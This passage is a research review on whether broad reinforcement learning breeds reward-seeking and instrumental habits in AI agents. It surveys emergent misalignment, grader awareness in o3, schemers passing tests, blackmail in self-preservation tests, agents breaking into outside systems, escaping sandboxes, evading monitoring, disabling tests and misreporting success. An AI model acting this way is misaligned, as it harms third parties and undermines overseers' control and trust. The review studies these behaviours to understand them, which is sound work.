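Developers also test models and change their training in response. They could, for example, offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, while a schemer that recognized the test would refuse. Testing can therefore remove some fitness-seekers but leave competent schemers. Mallen and Shlegeris add that networks rarely reach the highest possible reward, and that many current models probably finish training without ever trying some hacks that would have earned reward. Their model is useful for listing the candidates, but all of them can behave identically in training, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

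### A race between general and local reasoning

*Physics of RL*, a blog post from March 2026, turns part of this argument into equations. It sorts attempts at a task into two kinds. In one, the model reasons about what will be rewarded and acts on that. In the other, it relies on local skill, meaning habits that suit the particular environment. Let g be the share of attempts of the first kind, s_G the success rate on those attempts, and s_L the success rate on the others. The average reward is

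g s_G + (1 − g) s_L

Attempts that consider the grader and attempts that don't can both eventually reach a 100% success rate. Each kind of attempt improves in proportion to how often the model makes it. What the model learns in one environment may also transfer to others.

A simple case shows how these assumptions work together. Suppose training has N similar environments, grader reasoning transfers perfectly between them, and local skills don't transfer at all. Suppose also that everything is otherwise equally easy to learn. For a probability x, the log-odds are ln(x/(1 − x)). Gradient descent then changes the log-odds of the three quantities at these rates:

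g: N g(1 − g)(s_G − s_L)

s_G: N g s_G(1 − s_G)

s_L: (1 − g) s_L(1 − s_L)

The first line has the same form as the policy gradient for looking around, multiplied by N. With one environment and a small g, local skill gets nearly all the practice and soon succeeds so often that grader reasoning adds nothing. With many environments, grader reasoning gets a little practice in each, and all that practice improves the same skill.

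When g is small, only the product N × g matters. If both kinds of attempt start out equally successful, grader reasoning overtakes local skill when this product is above about 1. A model that reasons about the grader in 1% of attempts would need about 100 environments, and one that does so in 0.1% would need about 1,000. This boundary is a straight line on a log-log plot, which is the kind of scaling law the post reports.

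The threshold is lower when grader reasoning starts with a higher success rate than local skill, or improves faster. If grader reasoning starts at 50% and local skill at 20%, the product needs to be only about 0.3, so 30 environments are enough when g starts at 1%. If both start equal but grader reasoning improves twice as fast for the same practice, the threshold falls from 1 to ½.

Poor transfer raises the number of environments needed. If only a tenth of what the model learns in each environment transfers to the others, N in the first two lines becomes 1 + 0.1(N − 1), and the number of environments needed rises from 30 to about 290. If local skills transfer as well as grader reasoning does, the third line also gains a factor of N. All three quantities then change faster, but the outcome stays the same. More environments therefore favor a general pattern only if it transfers better than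 the alternatives.

The post also simulates up to 10,000 environments that vary in difficulty and similarity. The same kind of scaling appears, provided that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skill. The post notes that the equations could describe other widely useful patterns, including power-seeking. But if gathering resources wastes steps on most tasks, its average advantage may be negative, and more environments would then make the behavior disappear faster.

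These results come from a deliberately simple model, and the post reports no experiment that measures transfer or speed of improvement in a real model. The simple model treats reasoning about the grader and local skill as separate, although an agent that knows what a grader wants still has to be able to do it. One reader objects that reward-seeking may depend on local skill, in which case training might do better to improve that skill directly. The reader also points out that arithmetic generalizes widely too, so wide usefulness alone doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from ordinary competence.

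Starting habits matter in other models too. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes GRPO-style training when several strategies are equally good. If the grader's judgments are better than chance, training settles on whichever good strategy was most probable at the start. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar rich-get-richer effect. A model that already follows instructions in nearly every attempt would probably keep doing so wherever the grader rewards it, even if aiming at reward would earn just as much.

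### Grader reasoning in a real training run

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports something like the predicted rise during part of the reinforcement learning that produced the model o3, before any safety training. Over this period, the model's written reasoning increasingly referred to how its work might be scored or monitored. The increase appeared in both capability and alignment tests. It also appeared in an environment where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain it.

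A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models had learned about the grader and measured whether their behavior changed. They finetuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The choice doesn't affect how a program runs, so a difference between the copies shows whose preference they follow.

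Højmark and colleagues repeated this with three features of coding style at four points in o3's training. On average across 14 tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose, whether the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or the company's leadership, or with an invented European law. The model's choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

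The next experiments were about honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Point in training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
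| Late | 87% | 9% |

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a tendency that depends on the grader's preferences and carries over to situations outside training. In the fifth premise's terms, it looks more like an inclination than an ability, because the late model acted on the grader's preference even when, according to the documents, the developers wanted the opposite. But the experiment followed a single training run and did not vary the number of tasks, environments or graders, so it cannot show that diversity caused the rise.

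The practical effect may also be modest. In a discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a post that summarizes the paper, a reader quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness that the models did not put into words. Suppressing these signs lowered the reward in some training environments, but it mostly changed behavior in superficial ways, such as reducing habits of style and presentation that graders encourage.

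### From narrow training to broad misbehavior

Training rewards pleasing the grader, but some experiments have found that narrow training also leads to misbehavior that it never rewarded. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the finetuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, the misbehavior did not extend to unrelated questions.

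MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a similar effect with reinforcement learning. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, in its instructions or through invented documents, and then trained it on Anthropic's own programming environments. One hack made the program exit with a success code before the tests could run. The researchers tracked six kinds of misbehavior, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. All six started to rise at about the point where the model learned to hack, but did not rise in a comparison run that penalized hacking.

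In 12% of attempts at one test, the hacking model tried to sabotage code meant to detect reward hacking. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation but left much of the misbehavior in agentic tasks. More varied safety training worked better, as did inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. Inoculation prompting cut the final misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still hacked.

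Attempts to reproduce the result with other models have had less consistent outcomes. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), used four open models with 7 billion to 120 billion weights. Most learned to hack, but their average misalignment scores stayed between about 2% and 15%. A single test, in which a model could frame a colleague, accounted for much of the highest scores. The rate on that test reached 71% in one run.

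In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied training and no invented documents. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on programming environments that required many different hacks. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote something like "let's cheat" before hacking. Both models also hacked in some unfamiliar environments, but they often gave up after trying one exploit. Training produced essentially no increase in misalignment on the six tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues.

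These models did well in settings that resembled their training, whereas a general drive for reward should have improved them fairly evenly wherever reward could be gamed. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a toolkit of hacks and a slight inclination to use it, which is closer to a mixture of drives than to a fitness-seeker. They suggest that varied hacks might even make broad misalignment less likely, because a model can learn separate techniques without forming a single identity as a cheater. They also say the training may have been too short, or too narrow because almost all of it involved software.

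The result counts against a simple reading of the toy scaling laws but doesn't refute them. The laws predict a general pattern only above a certain level of diversity, and nobody knows what that level is for these models.

### When the general solution is easier

None of Betley and colleagues' examples rewarded a wish to enslave humans, and a model could have fitted them all by learning only to write insecure code. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models tend to learn more than that. When they finetuned language models in the ordinary way on harmful advice about a single subject, such as medicine, the models began to give harmful answers on other subjects too.

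The researchers then added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. With this penalty, the model learned to give bad medical advice while behaving normally elsewhere. The network can therefore represent the narrow solution, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

For a weight change of a given size, the general solution fitted the harmful examples better than the narrow one, so it was more efficient in much the same sense as the general circuit in grokking. It was also more stable, since random changes to the weights worsened its fit less. When the researchers started from the narrow solution and removed the penalty, further training moved the model back toward the general one.

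Here gradient descent clearly favored a broad tendency, making the model harmful everywhere rather than only about medicine. The usual explanation, that many tasks push on the same weights, doesn't apply because all the finetuning examples came from one narrow subject. A preference for efficient solutions would explain the result, but it leaves open why being harmful everywhere should take a smaller change than being harmful about medicine alone.

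Pretraining may explain why finetuning favors the general solution over the narrow one. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text. If pretraining has already built a component that represents harmful intentions in general, finetuning needs only to strengthen it. The narrow solution needs that change plus a condition that limits it to medicine. On this account, the shared component came from the many varied predictions of pretraining, which taught the model to recognize harmful people but did not reward harm.

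### Characters from pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this explanation. To predict text, a model must learn to continue the words of many kinds of people and fictional characters. On their account, later training mostly selects and refines one such character, the assistant. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character would respond that way. Someone who slips insecure code into a colleague's program is more likely to be malicious than someone who writes it for a class, so training on the first kind of example makes the assistant more malicious, while training on the second doesn't.

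The theory explains some results that have no obvious connection to reward. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. In another example, closer to the argument about resources, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with making paperclips, a standard example from stories about dangerous AI. They think it extremely implausible that anything in later training rewarded this.

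A broadly trained agent might therefore seek money or power because characters in its training text do, even if gathering resources never raised its reward. Reinforcement across many tasks could instead build a general habit that belongs to no familiar character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their model explains.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

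Inoculation prompting comes close to a direct test of the persona explanation. It keeps the rewarded actions the same and changes only what they imply about the assistant. If only the reward for those actions mattered, the misbehavior should spread just as far, but it spreads much less, which supports the persona explanation. Another interpretation is that the network learns to use the prompt as a cue, so that it hacks when someone has asked it to. It could learn this without any notion of character.

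Yudelson and Ivanov told two models during training that hacking was a sign of a profoundly unsafe system, while still rewarding it. The persona explanation predicts that this would increase misalignment, because an assistant that hacks despite the warning should look worse. They found no change. The models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning and may have learned to ignore it. The same models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers finetuned them on harmful examples. Learning by imitation may change the assistant's character more readily than reinforcement learning does, perhaps because the examples come from outside the model.

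The results from o3 fit reinforcement somewhat better than a change in persona. The model increasingly used whichever kind of quotation mark the grader was supposed to reward, and a preference for single quotation marks has almost nothing to do with a person's character. OpenAI also found no sign of a misaligned persona in the reasoning it examined. But pretraining text describes many students who study for the test, and o3 might have moved toward that kind of character.

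A cleaner experiment would use a habit that no character in the training text has. For example, each task could include a meaningless-looking code that reveals what its grader will check. Researchers would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments and graders, giving each copy the same total number of attempts. They would then test whether each copy still looks up the code when doing so takes time and reveals nothing. If the habit spreads further with more varied training, reinforcement across tasks is enough to create it.

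To test the persona explanation, the researchers would keep the reinforcement learning the same and vary the earlier training documents about how AI systems behave. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which more descriptions of badly behaved AI in pretraining led to worse behavior in the finished assistant. Golechha and colleagues found that documents about reward hacking raised misalignment in two of their four models before any reinforcement learning. If such documents also change how far a rewarded habit spreads, counting the tasks that reward the habit will not be enough to predict what the agent does elsewhere.

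## Instrumental habits observed in broadly trained agents

If the theory is right, agents already trained on thousands of tasks should explore unfamiliar places, try another method when one fails, and perhaps collect tools, money or access. Researchers have reported behavior like this, but each report has at least four possible explanations.

Training may have reinforced the behavior on many tasks until it became a habit. The agent may have reasoned that the behavior would help with the task at hand, as Bostrom's agent does. A language model may be imitating people or fictional machines from its training text. Or the reward may have been badly specified, so that it directly reinforced the behavior.

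| Explanation | Would the behavior appear where it is plainly useless? | Does it require human text in training? | Does it require a flawed grader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit reinforced across tasks | Often | No | No |
| Reasoning about the task | No | No | No |
| Imitation of text | If it suits the character | Yes | No |
| Badly specified reward | If graders paid for it in similar situations | No | Yes |

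### The XLand agents

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that DeepMind trained in XLand, a collection of simulated three-dimensional worlds. Software generated both the terrain and the games, many of which had several players. Each player's goal combined simple relations, such as one object being near another, and the network received this goal as an input. Each new generation of agents began by learning to copy the best agent of the previous one. The last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the games held out of training, all of which were also impossible for humans.

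The researchers watched the agents play and wrote extra tasks by hand to test what the agents could do. When an agent had not learned how to reach its goal, it often moved objects around until some arrangement earned reward. Agents also used objects as simple tools. When a goal could be met in several ways, an agent sometimes started on one and switched to another that turned out to be easier.

XLand agents learned from scratch and never read any text, so imitation can't explain these heuristics. The rules of each game determined the reward, which leaves little room for misspecification. Experimenting helps in almost any game whose solution isn't obvious, so the argument from many tasks implies that agents should learn to do it. But the heuristics were useful in these examples, so they could be abilities that the agents used when they helped, rather than habits. The descriptions also cover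 finished agents and don't show whether narrower training would have produced the same behavior.

DeepMind followed this work with *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), in which agents had several attempts at a game to discover its hidden rules. The agents explored as if testing hypotheses, and they adapted better when trained on richer tasks. This is further evidence that varied training teaches agents to experiment well, but it doesn't show that they experiment when there is nothing to find out.

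### Tests of language models

In language models, instrumental habits may also come from imitation. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of tests for behavior like that on Bostrom's list. They compared models trained directly for reward, such as OpenAI's o1, with models that had learned from human preferences, and expected the reward-trained models to show more instrumental behavior. In one early case, a model asked to make money tried to copy itself.

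Few training tasks could have rewarded a model for copying itself, so that case looks more like a plan or an imitation of fiction than a reinforced habit. The comparison between models is also hard to interpret, because o1 differs from the others in more than the source of its reward. Alparslan and colleagues avoided this problem by following one model through training. Its rate of instrumental reasoning rose and later fell to less than half its starting level, a pattern that steady reinforcement would not produce.

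The best-known tests concern self-preservation. The Jerusalem Post describes 2025 evaluations in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, working in a simulated company, attempted blackmail or other misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios. It was most likely to do so when it faced replacement or when its assigned goals conflicted.

Anthropic later concluded that the blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. That seems plausible, since threats to replace an AI are common in stories but rare in ordinary training tasks. Reasoning probably contributed too, because the model had to notice that a manager's secret gave it leverage. In later case studies by Anthropic, models disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model or shape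 an evaluation. Reinforcement across tasks is also a poor explanation for protecting another model, which would seldom help with a training task.

Rates from such tests don't necessarily hold in ordinary work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

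### Persistence past obstacles

Real incidents avoid some of these problems. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. Each model was doing a security exercise in which it had to find hidden text on a target machine. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. They said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

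In three of the cases, the model turned to outside systems after it failed to solve the exercise on its intended target or lost contact with that target. In the fourth, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package that it expected the target to install. It spent most of a long session trying to meet the package repository's registration requirements, and looked for an email account, a phone number and cryptocurrency to pay for the number.

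The original argument is about resources such as money and access. But here the model needed the money to get a phone number, the number to get an email account, and the account to carry out its plan. Anthropic found no evidence in any of the four cases of a goal beyond the assigned task. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about a standing preference for resources. They are more relevant to a habit of trying another way, which, like resources, helps with many different goals.

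Some evidence suggests that this persistence depended on the situation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task. The command for ending it was broken, and the model tried seven more times before the session ended. An internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down. Anthropic reran that model from the same point with a working way to quit and a promise of no penalty, and it quit within four turns every time. If the model had a general habit of persisting, it should have kept going in at least some of the reruns.

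Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When Anthropic replayed the decision, the model accessed the company's system in about 69% of runs. Adding a record showing that the business was real barely changed this rate. A banner saying that access was not permitted lowered it to about 23%, and most of the remaining access was reading. An explicit note from the operator lowered it to zero. This pattern is consistent with the model reasoning about the task from a mistaken assumption that the exercise covered the company.

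Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain in this way. Its written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated, and Anthropic at first thought this belief was the cause. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly made that judgment after only 1% of its actions. In replays of one decision point, the model said the target might be real about 11% of the time, and 88% of the time when the signs of reality were stronger. Even with the stronger signs, it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

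Another experiment inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model's turns between the reminder and the decision | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still in the context after three turns and meant the same thing, so an agent reassessing from scratch what the task allowed should have stopped just as often. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents. A reinforced habit of pressing on would explain it, but so would imitation, because a network trained to predict text learns to continue patterns already in the text.

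These incidents also come from an unusual kind of work. Anthropic points out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that security evaluations select for persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that evaluators run them thousands of times. An agent that behaves this way in a security evaluation may not do so in an ordinary task such as renaming photographs. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. This result doesn't give a rate of misbehavior, because few of those transcripts can have combined an impossible task with an accidental way out.

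### Milder cases in everyday settings

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behavior on real websites. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around the limits of a page-fetching tool. Anthropic says the models usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and the cases it has identified had minimal impact.

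Three of these four kinds of action look like the same persistence on a smaller scale, but the form submission does not. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model used its form to submit a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Nothing had blocked the model, and it gained nothing it could use later. A badly designed assignment explains this case without any instrumental habit.

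One reported behavior is closer to gathering resources. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as observing "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" when its staff tried out Claude Opus 4.6. These tokens give a program access to other systems. If the model collected more of them than its tasks could use, that would be evidence of a standing preference, as with Langosco and colleagues' agent, which collected chest keys it didn't need. If it took only the token it needed, ordinary reasoning about the task would be enough to explain the behavior.

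In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% and misrepresenting their success in about another 2%. Some agents disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't. Claiming success is useful whenever a person or program checks the work, so misrepresenting it fits a habit of pleasing the grader better than a habit of gathering resources.

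### Looking for the cause in training

Training could easily favor persistence if most of its tasks can be solved. Suppose that an agent meets an obstacle and tries another way with probability q. On most such tasks, another way exists and the agent finds it 30% of the time, while stopping earns nothing. On a share x of them, stopping is the right response and earns a reward of 1, while trying another way earns nothing. The average gradient toward trying another way is then

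q(1 − q)(0.3(1 − x) − x)

This is positive whenever x is below about 23%. If no task rewards stopping, any chance of finding another way is enough to make it positive. The agent may learn to tell the two kinds of obstacle apart, but only if training contains enough of both.

Anthropic found no single root cause for what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model argues its way past a rule or evidence that it should stop. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. Such excuses became less common as training continued, and milder kinds of biased reasoning didn't increase, so training did not seem to reinforce them consistently. But an agent can give fewer bad excuses while still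 learning to keep going, so these trends are weaker evidence about persistence itself.

A comparison between two versions of Mythos 5 is more informative. Anthropic had built some training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure, which raises x in the formula. Both versions started from the same point partway through training, but one trained with more of these and related tasks than the other, which was the released model. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more severely biased reasoning, the starting version averaged about 5.2, the version with the extra tasks about 2.8, and the released model about 4.1.

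That supports the idea that the mixture of tasks determines whether a model carries on when it should check. The test is confounded, though, because Anthropic had also changed the released model's rewards to penalize unnecessary clarifying questions, which might itself teach the same behavior.

Anthropic suspects but hasn't confirmed that reward hacking is the main reason some models try to leave a sandbox, the closed-off computer in which a test runs. In simulated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. All three trained on many kinds of tasks, so broad training alone can't explain the differences.

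An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, provides the clearest case of a habit spreading to tasks where it had no use. In February 2026, during the model's reinforcement learning, Anthropic noticed that it was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned one. Some training environments had mentioned a reviewer, and Anthropic thinks the habit generalized from those. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. Reinforcement, unlike reasoning about the task, explains why the model wrote to a reader who wasn't there. However, the habit probably began with graders that such notes could influence, so a badly specified reward may have been part of the cause.

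### The missing experiment

None of these cases shows how much the number of tasks contributes. Researchers could measure this by giving copies of one model the same total amount of reinforcement learning and varying how many tasks reward a particular instrumental behavior. For example, each copy could make 100,000 attempts spread over 2,000 tasks, all of which let the agent collect passes before it starts. The passes would open something useful on some tasks and make no difference on the others.

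| Copy | Tasks where passes help | Attempts at each of these tasks | Total attempts where passes help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| D | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |

The researchers would then use new tasks where the passes open nothing, the instructions say so, and collecting each one wastes a step. They would also ask the agent what the passes do, to check that it understood. If copy C collects more useless passes than copy A, spreading the reward over many tasks matters in itself. If A, B and C behave alike but D collects more, the effect depends on how often collecting passes helped during training. If no copy collects any, training has taught the ability to collect passes but no standing preference for collecting them.

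As in the test of abstractness, the agent knows when the means is useless, so sensible reasoning about the task can't explain pursuing it. A program would give reward only for finishing the task, and the passes would be an invented object with no role in familiar stories. The researchers should test each copy several times during training, because methods like GRPO stop reinforcing a choice once every attempt includes it.

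No published experiment seems to do all of this. The closest may be one in which Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. The model before this training and several public models misbehaved less. In a related Anthropic simulation, a model trained to cheat attacked another company in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

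Those results show that training on flawed rewards can produce behavior that persists well beyond the original tasks. But comparing the model with an earlier version doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because the two differ in both how much training they had and what that training rewarded. To test whether breadth matters, at least for cheating, researchers could train separate copies on 5, 20 and 80 of the environments, with the same number of attempts and successful cheats. They would then need to test the copies on a task where cheating is possible but earns no reward.
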